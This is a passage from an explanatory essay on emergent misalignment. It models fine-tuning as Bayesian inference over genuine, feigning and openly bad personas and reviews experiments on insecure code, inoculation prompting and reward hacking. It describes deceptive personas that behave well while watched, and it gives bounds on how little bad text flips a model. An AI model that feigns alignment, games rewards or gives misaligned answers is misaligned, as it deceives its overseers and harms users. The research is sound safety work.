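The feigning persona in the example reveals itself in 1 of every 20 answers. A more careful one would be harder to distinguish from the genuine persona, using either good or bad examples. Suppose it imitates the genuine persona perfectly during training, including its error rate of 0.1%. The likelihood ratio between the two is then 1 for every example, so the odds remain 10 to 1 in favor of the genuine persona. After a bad example, the genuine persona has a probability of 10%, the feigning one 1%, and the openly bad one 89%.

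The imbalance is therefore greatest when a pretender slips rarely, but still far more often than a sincere assistant errs. If the pretender slips 0.2% of the time and the sincere assistant errs 0.01% of the time, one bad example favours the pretender by 20 to 1, and it takes about 1,600 good examples to offset it. As the pretender's rate falls towards the sincere assistant's, good and bad examples both become less useful for telling the two apart.

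This also limits what Nardo's essay could establish about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people or a model of their preferences rate highly. Nardo argued that deceptive personas would survive RLHF because they behave well when watched, and that RLHF might even make chatbots worse. A commenter asked what would strengthen these personas relative to sincere ones, since both earn the same rewards. Training on good behaviour doesn't expose a perfect pretender, but under the Bayesian model it doesn't favour the pretender over the sincere persona either. In the example, this training only removes the openly bad persona and shares out its 1%, so the pretender can rise from 9% to at most 9.1%.

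### Whether conversations drift towards the pretender

Nardo conjectured that long conversations end with the pretender, because each line has some chance of being one that only the pretender would say. Such a line permanently rules out the sincere character, but no line can rule out the pretender. As evidence, Nardo cited conversations in which Bing became rude and never became polite again. However, users had reason to share the strangest conversations, so these examples cannot show how often conversations typically go wrong.

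Commenters found a mistake in the reasoning. One proposed a toy case in which Luigi always writes A and Waluigi writes A or B with equal probability. The odds start even, and each A doubles the odds in favor of Luigi. The chance of a B on the next line therefore falls with each A, and the chance that a B ever appears approaches 50%, the prior probability of Waluigi. A good line lowers Waluigi's probability only slightly, but good lines are common, so the small updates add up.

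The same balance holds in the three-persona example. If the assistant writes its own next answer, there is a 1.34% chance that the genuine persona's weight drops to 6.7% and a 98.66% chance that it rises to 91.1%. The average is 0.0134 × 6.7% + 0.9866 × 91.1% = 90%, its starting value. For an ideal Bayesian that continues its own text, every persona's weight is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present one, so there is no drift towards the pretender on average.

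Nardo conceded that the objector might be right about the maths, and made two weaker claims instead. The first was that training had already removed pretenders who slip half the time, leaving those who wait for a particular phrase. The second was that the sincere character gains ground slowly and can lose it again, while the pretender can take over in a single step. Both claims are compatible with the martingale result, which allows sudden collapses even though the average does not move.

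Other commenters tried to defend the original conjecture by pointing out that a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When older lines drop out of the window, the model loses the evidence they provided. Suppose the window holds ten lines in the toy case, and Waluigi writes only B once he has revealed himself. Ten As bring Waluigi's probability down to 1/1025, and it cannot fall any further. Each new line then has a chance of about 1 in 2,050 of being a B, which would rule out Luigi. A B will eventually appear, and the chatbot will then be stuck as Waluigi, because new Bs will replace the ones that drop out of the window.

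Nardo (2023), in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, turned this reply into a small model with a friendly token, an unfriendly token and a blank. The window eventually fills with unfriendly tokens, whatever text it starts from. The mathematics is sound, but this may take a very long time. With a window of 100 lines instead of ten, the toy chatbot would write an average of about 2.5 × 10³⁰ lines before its first B.

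Commenters on the follow-up also raised practical doubts. Neel Nanda, who studies how neural networks work internally, doubted that users often exceed a window as long as GPT-4's, which was then 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Robert_AIZI noted that a chatbot can keep a fixed opening, such as hidden instructions, while dropping later text. If the opening identifies the character as Luigi, the drift disappears. Tomek Korbak added that language models give every token some probability, so even an exposed Waluigi can switch back. Nardo answered that the trap would be inescapable if the model always chose its most probable token. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* had already acknowledged another trap besides the pretender, in which a model gets stuck repeating a phrase such as "the dog and".

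Real models are not ideal Bayesians. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) derived tests of the martingale property for data whose order carries no information. They found violations in three experiments and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The commenters' proof is therefore not guaranteed to apply to an actual chatbot. But violations could go in either direction, and would support the conjecture only if they consistently favoured the pretender.

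### Why chosen training data is different

The objection that defeats the claim about conversations does not defeat the claim about fine-tuning, because it assumes that bad answers appear at the rate the model predicts. In the three-persona example, that rate is 1.34%, but a developer can choose any rate for a fine-tuning dataset. In the insecure-code dataset it was 100%, so there were no small updates towards sincerity to balance the large updates away from it.

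If a share q of the training examples is bad, the gradient rule makes the average push on each persona proportional to q − b, where b is the model's current rate of bad answers. The break-even point is therefore q = b. Training pushes the model away from the genuine persona when q is above b and back toward it when q is below b. Good examples move a well-behaved model so little because it already assigns them high probability.

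Under exact Bayesian inference, the share of bad examples in a large dataset also determines which persona wins. With the error rates above, the genuine persona wins if fewer than about 1.3% of the examples are bad. Between 1.3% and 36%, the feigning persona wins, because the data look like the output of an assistant that behaves well most of the time and badly now and then. Above 36%, the openly bad persona wins, and two bad examples with no good ones are enough to raise its probability to 97%. Nardo's feigning persona is thus a better explanation for the results of training on a mixture than on bad examples alone, where the evidence favors a persona that rarely pretends.

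Deliberately chosen examples are an odd kind of evidence. If a friend photographs only wet pavements, you can't learn from the photographs how often it rains. Likewise, a reader who knew that a researcher had selected 6,000 flawed replies on purpose would not conclude much about the assistant, but ordinary fine-tuning does not correct for how the examples were chosen.

### A theorem on how much bad text is enough

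In the same year as Nardo's essay, Wolf and colleagues turned the idea of a hidden bad character into a theorem about prompts. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, gives every sentence a score from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good on some kind of behaviour, such as politeness. A model's behaviour is the average score of the sentences it produces. Three quantities describe its ill-behaved component:

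- α is the component's weight before any prompt.
- β is a lower bound on how well each sentence distinguishes it from the well-behaved component. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence from bad to good, meaning the average evidence per sentence when the bad component is writing, and it has to hold however much text has come before.
- γ is a negative number that the bad component's average score never exceeds, whatever the prompt.

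The theorem states that, for any small ε, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The first term covers the sentences needed to make the two components about equally likely. The bad component starts at a disadvantage of about log 1/α, and each sentence in its style reduces this disadvantage by at least β on average, so closing the gap takes about (log 1/α)/β sentences. The other terms cover the extra sentences needed to get close to the bad component's own behaviour and to leave a margin of safety. Since α enters only through its logarithm, making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only about 6.9/β sentences.

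For the three personas, we can treat the openly bad one as the bad component, so α = 0.01. The feigning persona is the hardest to tell apart from it, which gives a β of about 1.9. If bad answers score −1 and good ones +1, the openly bad persona averages −0.6. For an ε of 0.1, the formula gives (4.6 + 2.3 + 1.4)/1.9 = 4.4, so five bad answers are guaranteed to be enough. Calculating the average directly shows that two are enough, since they bring it to −0.55. The shortest effective prompt may therefore be much shorter than the length the theorem guarantees will work.

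Wolf and colleagues then estimated these quantities in Llama 2 13B Chat, Meta's RLHF-trained model. Nobody can extract a model's true bad component, so they used a stand-in, a copy fine-tuned to show the negative side of agreeableness. The estimated β was about 20. Across the behaviours they tried, log 1/α was between 18 and 30, which puts the bad component's weight between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. Even so, the fitted curve implied that about three sentences from the bad copy would bring the odds of the bad component to even, and the chat model did start behaving badly after a similar number. Some of the measured β may reflect the copy's wording rather than its badness, so the figures are better evidence of how fast a rare style can take over than of how fast a rare character can.

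Good text helps in this framework. A second theorem shows that when a model starts with a well-behaved prompt, the amount of bad text needed to change its behavior grows in proportion to the prompt's length. The constant of proportionality is β′/β, where β′ is an upper limit on the average evidence from a good sentence. The estimates of 30 for β′ and 20 for β both come from text by the bad copy, so they don't show how much weaker good evidence is. In the experiment, Llama's default aligning prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. Good text therefore had a modest effect even against an openly bad component, just as five good examples were enough to remove the openly bad persona above.

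A third theorem concerns conversations and fits the commenters' objection to Nardo. While the model is still behaving well, its replies count as evidence for the good component, so a user needs more bad text in a conversation than in a single prompt. Generating several answers and keeping the best one adds little protection, because the amount of bad text needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. With a β of 20, choosing the best of 1,000 answers adds about a third of a sentence.

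These results all come from prompts given to a model with fixed weights. The same arithmetic would apply to training examples if fine-tuning were exact Bayesian updating, but gradient training limits the effect of each example, so the prompt lengths can't be converted into numbers of fine-tuning examples.

The comparison with a pretrained model comes closest to Nardo's claim that training for a good trait makes its opposite easier to bring out. For both behaviours tested, Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times smaller before RLHF than after it. They conjectured that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but make each bad sentence stronger evidence for it. If RLHF doubled log 1/α and multiplied β by five, the amount of text needed to make the odds even would fall by 60%, even though the model would misbehave far less often unprovoked.

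## How the request changes what an example proves

Insecure code is poor evidence of malice if the user asked for it, because a helpful persona might write it too. The inference account allows for this because the likelihood pₖ(y | x) depends on the prompt x as well as the response y. The same response can therefore be strong evidence of malice after one prompt and weak evidence after another.

Suppose a teacher asks the three-persona assistant for code with a security hole to show a class. A well-meaning assistant would usually write it. The table compares this with the earlier case, in which nobody asked for the hole. The figures are again invented, and the personas start with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%.

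| Persona | Chance of insecure code, unrequested | After one unrequested example | Chance of insecure code, requested | After one requested example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.1% | 6.7% | 90% | 89.8% |
| Feigning | 5% | 33.6% | 92% | 9.2% |
| Openly bad | 80% | 59.7% | 95% | 1.1% |

When the user requests the code, the likelihood ratio between the openly bad persona and the genuine one falls from 800 to 1.06 (0.95/0.90). In gradient training, the push on the openly bad persona's score falls from 0.59 to 0.0005.

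Even a ratio of 1.06 can add up over many examples. The openly bad persona starts at odds of 1 to 90, a gap of 4.5 in natural logarithms, and each requested example reduces that gap by 0.054. About 83 independent examples would make the two personas equally likely. So 6,000 requested examples should leave the assistant's character unchanged only if good and bad characters grant such requests almost equally often, or if examples this similar count for far less than independent evidence.

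Developers can also put an instruction in a system prompt, before the whole conversation. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" changes which character is probably speaking. Unlike the teacher's request, it would not lead a well-meaning character to write sabotage. Suppose it raises the openly bad persona's weight to 95%, leaving 3% for the feigning persona and 2% for the genuine one. A piece of sabotage then raises that weight only from 95% to 99.8%, and the push is 0.05 instead of 0.59.

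### The same code with a reason attached

To test the effect of the request, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure replies from their main dataset but had the users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The requests varied in wording and stated purpose across examples. Models trained on this educational dataset showed no broad misalignment on the standard questions. The team hypothesized that the assistant's perceived intent during training matters, not just the content of its replies.

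*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on the educational dataset wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original one. They had learned to write insecure code without becoming malicious, as the inference account predicts, rather than simply learning less.

*Nature*'s referees interpreted the result differently. In the *Peer Review File*, the first called it striking evidence that fine-tuning in effect infers the motives that would have led a model to produce an output, and then strengthens them. The second objected that this interpretation treats the model too much like a person. This referee suggested that the educational requests might just be strong contextual anchors, with the model responding to harmless cues in one dataset and to their absence in the other. Betley's team replied that many other kinds of bad advice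 also cause misalignment, and pointed again to the traces of personas inside models, but neither point establishes what effect the request has.

*Conditional misalignment* came closer to testing the second referee's idea. It put the standard questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class, with a note that the purpose was legitimate. Copies of GPT-4.1 trained on the educational dataset then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, including one, to the question about gender roles, that women belong in the kitchen. With the same message, the rate was near zero for copies trained on secure code. In GPT-4o, the effect was much smaller, at 0.3%. So in GPT-4.1, at least, the request did not fully cancel the evidence in the code, and some of the misalignment had become tied to prompts about teaching.

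### Asking for the bad behaviour on purpose

Inoculation prompting uses the educational control as a training method. Developers who have to train on flawed data add a request for the flaw, or an excuse for it, to the training prompts, and leave that text out when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 separately on three datasets, putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example. The datasets contained the insecure code, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how work is scored instead of doing the task), and unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three caused emergent misalignment without the added sentence and very little with it. The models trained with the sentence still wrote insecure code, hacked rewards and professed odd tastes when tested without it. The misalignment rates are not comparable with Betley's, because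 Tan's team counted any answer with an alignment score below 50 as misaligned, while Betley's team used 30.

Nothing in the third dataset is harmful, which makes it a useful case for the inference account. If training only spread harmful content from one subject to others, a liking for recorder solos should have no such effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model nonetheless picks up malign intent from the data and the system prompt explains this intent away, much as the lorry explains the wet pavement.

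Their control prompts support this for insecure code. A prompt describing a model whose code often has a subtle error prevented most of the misalignment. A placebo with nearly the same wording, which mentioned only that users often ask for code, did not. In another experiment, the team first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers under the Alice prompt, and it still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, so that the model had not learned to associate Alice with German, the same prompt did not keep the German from spreading beyond it.

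Other results fit this explanation less well. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a model that had been told to love owls. This raised how often GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. A training prompt about loving owls prevented the change, and so did one about hating them, but one about loving birds in general did not. The word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the attitude. For insecure code, prompts with the word "malicious" also worked much better than "You are evil", although both describe a bad character.

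Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently studied the method under the same name in *Inoculation Prompting*. They measured whether it stops a model from learning the unwanted behaviour itself, rather than broad misalignment. They trained Qwen 2 7B on programming solutions that passed the one test shown in the prompt by hard-coding its answer. When the prompt also included an instruction to write code that works only for that test, the model picked up less of the hacking. They tried four such instructions, and with two of them the model wrote correct programs more often than before training, even though every training example was a hack. Four instructions unrelated to hacking, such as one not to write any code in C#, did much worse.

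Wichers and colleagues also found a way to choose such instructions in advance. Instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour before training tended to protect better. The correlation was 0.90 for a false pattern in restaurant reviews, 0.69 for toxic replies on Reddit, and 0.57 both for flattering users about their mathematics and for reward hacking in another model, Mixtral. We would expect this if an example has less effect when the prompt already makes it probable. In Qwen 2, however, none of the instructions produced any hacking before training, yet they still protected the model. They may have made a hack more probable, but not common enough to appear in a sample. The experiment did not measure that probability.

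Anthropic has used the method in production. According to *Conditional misalignment*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the company (2025) found that reward hacking during reinforcement learning led to emergent misalignment, which inoculation prompting substantially reduced. The added text can tell the model that reward hacking is allowed on coding tasks. A hack then no longer cheats the user, so it is much weaker evidence of a dishonest character.

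### Honest errors and knowing ones

A wrong answer that nobody asked for can still come from ignorance, as can a clumsy security flaw. An error should therefore be stronger evidence of bad character if the model can reliably give the right answer. Suppose an honest assistant gives 110 instead of 108 in one sum out of 50, and a saboteur does so in 20 out of 50. The saboteur is then 20 times as likely to make that error. An honest assistant might place the Eiffel Tower in the Gulf of Mexico once in 100,000 answers. Even if a saboteur does so only once in 50, the saboteur is 2,000 times as likely to make that error.

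One way to test this idea is to compare subtle errors with obvious ones, as Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and then write a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one for each. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of error made it broadly misaligned, and the subtle errors had a slightly larger effect.

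The small difference is weak evidence that skilful sabotage causes more misalignment than clumsy error. Models trained on obvious errors more often gave satirical or absurd answers, which the grading counted as incoherent rather than misaligned, and this may explain some of the gap. More importantly, GPT-4o wrote both sets of errors on instruction and could presumably have answered most of the questions correctly. The experiment therefore compared concealed errors with obvious ones and included no honest mistakes.

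*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) varied how far the training answers departed from what the model itself regarded as true. Researchers at LASR Labs had Qwen3.6-27B answer questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports incorrectly, then rewrite its answers three times to make them more wrong. Another model rated the answers, and the researchers sorted them into five levels. In one set of examples, the mildest error put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid and the most extreme had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen on each level, without the instruction to err. When the training examples were about mathematics, the misalignment rate on Betley's questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme.

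In all four subjects, misalignment was higher where the original model had given the training answers a lower probability relative to the correct ones, with correlations above 0.8. The fine-tuned copies gave wrong answers in conversation but still favoured the true ones in multiple-choice questions. Their internal activity also shifted towards dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism. These results are consistent with learning the character of a liar, although wilder errors differ from mild ones in more ways than the probability the original model gave them.

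In a second experiment, the researchers chose 12 facts from recent news on which the model strongly favoured the truth. For each fact, they wrote two datasets that asserted the same false version. For the first, they told the model to assert the false fact without admitting that it was false. For the second, they described a world in which the false fact was true and had its own consequences. The second dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and it usually led the model to treat the false fact as true.

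The more strongly a model trained on the first version still favoured the truth, the more misaligned it was, with a correlation of 0.96 excluding one outlier, Pluto. Errors the model still recognised as false therefore caused more misalignment than errors it came to accept, as the inference account implies. But the study attributes the misalignment to an inconsistency between what the model asserts and what it still represents as true, which doesn't require a choice among characters. One result also counts against a simple version of persona selection, in which the traits expressed in the data determine the outcome. Before training, both versions of the data scored about equally on measures of dishonesty, manipulativeness and evil in the model's activity, yet one caused more misalignment.

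### An explanation or a switch

The second referee's objection to the educational control also applies more generally. The sentence added to the prompt may not change what the examples imply about character. The model may instead learn to be just as bad as usual, but only when the prompt contains that sentence.

The two readings predict different results. If the prompt explains the behaviour away, an irrelevant sentence should not help, and the narrow habit can survive without the prompt. Restoring the prompt should then produce no more general malice than the same prompt would in an untrained model. If the prompt acts as a switch, any distinctive sentence should help, the narrow habit should disappear along with the malice, and restoring the sentence should bring both back.

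A small extension of the mixture shows how both could be partly right. Let the log odds of a bad persona over a genuine one be u, plus an extra v whenever a certain sentence is in the prompt. If every training example contains the sentence, gradient training raises u and v together, whatever the sentence means, because nothing in the data separates them. Suppose training raises the log odds with the sentence from −4.5 to +4.5. Half of the rise goes into v, so without the sentence the log odds end at 0, and the probability of the bad persona is 50%, compared with 99% when the sentence is present. If the network can adjust v three times as easily as u, the probability without the sentence is about 10%.

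If the sentence is instead "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and it puts the log odds of the bad persona at +3 before any training, training has to add only 1.5. If half of that goes into u, the bad persona's probability without the sentence rises from 1% to about 2%. A meaningful prompt should therefore protect better than a meaningless one, though a meaningless one may still protect a good deal.

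The evidence on irrelevant prompts is mixed. Tan's placebo prompt did not suppress misalignment in GPT-4.1, but Maxime Riché, one of Tan's co-authors, and a colleague later reported that prompts unrelated to the data can suppress it about as well as meaningful ones. Another experiment trained copies of Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice and tested them, with no added prompt, on 41 questions unrelated to medicine.

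| Prompt during training | Misalignment rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 37.4% |
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant" | 3.6% |
| Neutral facts, such as one about mosquitoes in Iceland | 14.3% |
| 2,500 paraphrases of the "malicious" prompt | 16.7% |
| No fine-tuning at all | 3.7% |

Two results are hard to reconcile with explaining away. Neutral facts removed more than half of the misalignment. A set of paraphrases protected against it much less than the original sentence did, even though each paraphrase explains the bad advice equally well. This may be because a varied set of sentences works less well as a switch than a single fixed one.

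The copies trained with neutral facts also had a new weakness. On the eight standard questions, their misalignment rate rose from 0.4% to 22.6% when the training facts were in the prompt, and unfamiliar facts about Venus or the Sahara had much the same effect. The original model gave almost no misaligned answers with such prompts. Restoring the "malicious" sentence produced a rate of 36.8% in the copies trained with it and 39.7% in the original model, so this result isn't evidence that the training hid anything.

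The results for the medical habit are more revealing. A judge rated, from 0 to 1, how closely answers to new medical questions matched the bad advice in the data. Copies trained with the "malicious" prompt scored 0.05 without it and 0.79 with it, so this habit also depended on the prompt. In Tan's experiments on GPT-4.1, the habit still appeared without the prompt, and the same was true of models trained on the educational code. A pure switch cannot easily explain those two cases.

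The Qwen2.5-14B experiment also examined a direction in the network's activations that separates misaligned copies from the original. Removing this direction from a misaligned copy cut the rate of bad answers from 24.9% to 3.9%. Among copies trained with an added prompt, whether the prompt was meaningful had no detectable effect on their position along this direction, after controlling for how much bad behaviour each prompt suppressed. When their training prompts were restored, the copies moved about halfway back towards the fully misaligned one, which suggests that much of the change was still present but inactive. However, a well-behaved copy trained on correct medical advice lay 61% of the way from the original to the misaligned copy, so the direction partly measures medical training. The experiment also covered only one model and one dataset.

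A prompt that limits the bad behaviour to one subject gives a cleaner test, because a model that obeys it should behave well on everything else. Gautam and Shah trained three open models on reckless advice about extreme sports, with a prompt that described the assistant as giving such advice but otherwise harmless. Without the prompt, the models were almost never misaligned. With it, 28.9% to 40.4% of their answers to the standard questions were misaligned, which obeying the prompt cannot explain.

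*Conditional misalignment* went further by using a prompt that almost fully explained the data. The prompt told GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious errors and otherwise be truthful and helpful, and the model was then trained on its own wrong answers under that prompt. Because the prompt already produces such answers, they should be almost no evidence about the model's character. Yet when the prompt was included in testing, 11.6% of answers to the standard questions were still misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's errors. A similar change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. In GPT-4.1, then, a better explanation of the data roughly halved the misalignment seen under the prompt, but explaining away doesn't account for the rest.

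## How many bad examples it takes

The insecure-code dataset contained only flawed replies. Real training data are mostly sound but include some wrong or harmful answers, so developers need to know how many a dataset can contain before the model's character changes. We can predict this number from the likelihood ratios of single examples, then compare the prediction with experiments on mixtures of good and bad examples, small datasets and examples placed in a prompt.

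### The break-even share

Let g be the chance that the genuine persona gives a bad answer, f the chance that the feigning persona does, and q the share of bad examples in the training data. Each bad example adds log(f/g) to the log odds of feigning over genuine, and each good one subtracts log[(1 − g)/(1 − f)]. Over a large dataset, the evidence balances when

q log(f/g) = (1 − q) log[(1 − g)/(1 − f)]

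Solving for q gives the break-even share:

q* = log[(1 − g)/(1 − f)] / (log(f/g) + log[(1 − g)/(1 − f)])

With the three-persona example's error rates of 0.1% and 5%, q* is 0.050/3.96, which is the 1.3% found earlier.

Exact Bayesian updating makes the change abrupt. In a dataset of 6,000 examples, the evidence for the two personas balances at about 76 bad examples, and one more is enough to outweigh the prior odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the genuine persona. The probability of the feigning persona, relative to the genuine one, rises from 0.1% with 75 bad examples to 99.3% with 78. If the examples are so similar that all 6,000 count as only 60 independent ones, the break-even point rises to 134 bad examples, or 2.2%, and the change is gradual.

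The threshold moves a long way when the error rates change. The table gives the break-even share for several pairs of personas.

| Better persona's error rate | Worse persona's error rate | Break-even share of bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 4.0% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 19% |
| 5% | 80% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 40% |

The break-even share of bad examples always lies between the two personas' error rates. If the share equals either persona's error rate, the data look just like that persona's output and favour it. So for any measured threshold, one of the competing personas must misbehave less often than the threshold on the training prompts, and the other more often.

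Bad examples need to make up only 0.14% of the data to favour a pretender that slips 0.2% of the time over a genuine persona that errs 0.1% of the time. But a model that adopted this pretender would behave almost exactly as before, so the change would be impossible to notice.

### Working backwards from measured mixtures

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers, always 6,000 in total, and tested it on 44 questions. Subtly wrong health advice caused misalignment once it made up 25% of the answers. Insecure code had to make up 75%, and even then the misalignment was mild. At 5%, the misalignment score was 0% in both cases. The researchers caution that these figures are not lower bounds, since earlier data-poisoning studies changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data.

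Both thresholds are far above 1.3%. If the genuine persona errs 0.1% of the time, a threshold between 5% and 25% for health advice implies a rival that gives bad advice on 25% to 90% of health questions. That rival seems to be the openly bad persona rather than the feigning one, and the table's 19% threshold for genuine against openly bad falls within the 5% to 25% range. But under exact Bayesian inference, the feigning persona should win when 5% of the examples are bad, and should then give bad answers about 5% of the time. Wang's team saw none. Either GPT-4o has no feigning persona, or that persona doesn't give bad answers to questions like those in the test.

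The result for code is harder to reconcile with exact Bayesian inference. A break-even share of 75% would require a rival persona that writes secure code about once in a billion replies. Even a share of 50% would require one that writes insecure code 99.9% of the time. These rates become reasonable only if the genuine persona often writes insecure code too. If it does so 30% of the time, a 75% share requires a rival that does so 98% of the time. But the original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code.

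Gradient training does better here because it blends personas to match the data and has no tipping point, so 25% bad data should lead to roughly 25% bad answers on that subject if training lasts long enough. The rate of bad answers on other subjects can still be tiny. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* found that the two rates follow a straight line when plotted on a bell-curve scale, and that changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moves a model along that line. Qwen and Llama models of different sizes share approximately the same line.

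Suppose that, on this scale, the rate on unrelated questions is two standard deviations below the rate on the training subject. A rate of 5% on the training subject then corresponds to 0.01% elsewhere, 25% to 0.4%, 75% to 9%, and 95% to 36%. With a gap of only one standard deviation, 25% on the training subject corresponds to 5% elsewhere. These gaps are invented, and the study varied the training settings rather than the share of bad data, but the calculation shows how a smooth change in the persona weights could look like a threshold in a test too small to detect rates well below 1%.

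A measurement inside GPT-4o also suggests that the change is gradual. Wang's team tracked a feature of the model's internal activity that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. When 5% of the training data was bad, whether code or health advice, this feature was already substantially more active, even though the model gave no misaligned answers in the test.

The difference between health and code may be partly due to the test. Ten of Wang's 44 questions were about health, so models trained on bad health advice faced questions close to their training data. Models trained on code sometimes answered with code, which the grader did not count as misaligned. The form of the question matters too. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers formatted as Python code, misalignment rates rose in all their insecure-code models, including some that had shown no misalignment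 on the original questions. So the threshold for the same training data can differ between tests.

### How much bad data is enough

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied datasets that contained only bad examples. They trained OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, on parts of each of Wang's datasets of bad advice about cars, careers and education. After training on all 5,900 examples of bad career advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. A random 5% of the examples, or 295, had at least as large an effect as the full set. Training on 1%, or 59 examples, caused little misalignment.

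The failure with 59 examples may be due more to the short training than to the evidence. In batches of 16, they provide only four training steps, and the usual set-up takes ten steps to raise the learning rate to its full value. The researchers therefore also repeated examples so that training took as many steps as with the full dataset. The 59 most influential examples then produced most of the full effect, while the 59 least influential produced hardly any.

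Paulo's team ranked the examples by estimating how far training on each one would push the model towards misaligned answers on the test questions. Retraining on different tenths of the data confirmed the ranking. The most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by 20 percentage points compared with a random tenth, and the least influential tenth lowered it by 20.

Under the inference account, we would expect bad examples to have unequal weights, because some bad advice is harder to reconcile with good intentions. The most influential examples did tend to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident. But these traits explained only part of the ranking, and choosing examples by them worked less well than choosing by estimated influence. The rankings also differed between models. For career and education advice, the rankings from two models were sometimes negatively correlated, whereas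 rankings from different training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. The account can accommodate this if each model has its own personas and likelihoods, but then a reader cannot work out an example's weight from the example alone.

Adding examples beyond the first few hundred tended to lower the misalignment rate slightly. If the personas are fixed, neither exact Bayes nor gradient training can explain this, because more bad examples should never make a bad persona less probable. Longer training may change the personas themselves, so that the ordinary assistant learns to give bad career advice but still behaves well on other topics.

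Insecure code seems to need more examples. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on it and compared them with copies trained on secure code. They tested the models with 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. They trained each model twice, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned both times. Three others did so once. In the runs that led to misalignment, the last saved version without a significant effect had been trained on roughly 1,000 to 4,600 examples (8 to 36 batches of 128).

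By that point, the models had on average completed 93% of their learning of the coding task. This timing partly fits gradient training, in which a rare persona gains weight slowly at first. But once the ordinary assistant has learned to write insecure code, another insecure reply should no longer favour a malicious persona very much, so the likelihood ratio should be moving towards 1 just when the misalignment appears. The Bayesian account can explain this only if a malicious persona still predicts the exact replies noticeably better, which a measure of how often the code is insecure would not detect.

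Betley's team had also found that versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B trained on secure and insecure code began to differ on coding before about 40 training steps, and on measures of alignment only after that. The team doubted that stopping training early would be a reliable remedy, because coding performance kept improving after the models diverged. But Schreiber and Goldstein reported that stopping early avoided misalignment in five of seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill.

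Their result for GPT-4o tests exact Bayes more directly. Reducing the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. Exact Bayes would have given the same posterior at both learning rates, because the examples were the same. The number of bad examples needed therefore depends on the size of the training steps, as it does in the gradient version.

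None of these fine-tuning experiments shows that one bad example is enough. The smallest effective set contained 59, which the researchers had picked for their influence and repeated about a hundred times. In the three-persona case, just two bad examples were enough under exact Bayesian updating.

### What the examples ask the model to do

The same number of bad examples can have very different effects depending on the kind of task. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built twelve datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained models on bad responses from one combination and tested them on all twelve. Misalignment spread more to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject. For example, a model trained on bad tutoring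 misbehaved more on tutoring prompts in every subject than a model trained on bad critiques did.

Misalignment was typically highest when the training and test tasks matched. If every prompt shared the same persona weights, the same task would show the most misalignment whichever dataset researchers used for training, so some of the evidence must have changed the weights only for similar tasks. Prompts also differed in how much room they left for a bad answer. A model can give plausible but harmful advice about a risky investment, but it can hardly write a harmful summary of a mathematics passage without producing nonsense.

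The format of the prompts can greatly change how much misalignment a dataset causes, even when the content stays the same. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found this by rewriting the prompts in datasets of bad medical advice, unpopular tastes and insecure code. The result is consistent with the inference account, because the likelihood of a response depends on its prompt, but it means that the number of bad responses is a poor measure of the evidence in a dataset.

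Askin's team also trained a small network from scratch on artificial sequences, where they could control the prior. Each task had two possible answers, arbitrarily labelled aligned and misaligned. After they trained the network to give the misaligned answer in one combination of subject and task, the change spread further for tasks it had previously learned well. This fits the idea that an error is more informative when the model could reliably have given the right answer. For a hard task, including more misaligned examples in pretraining made the change spread further, as one would expect if pretraining sets the prior.

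### Counting examples in a prompt

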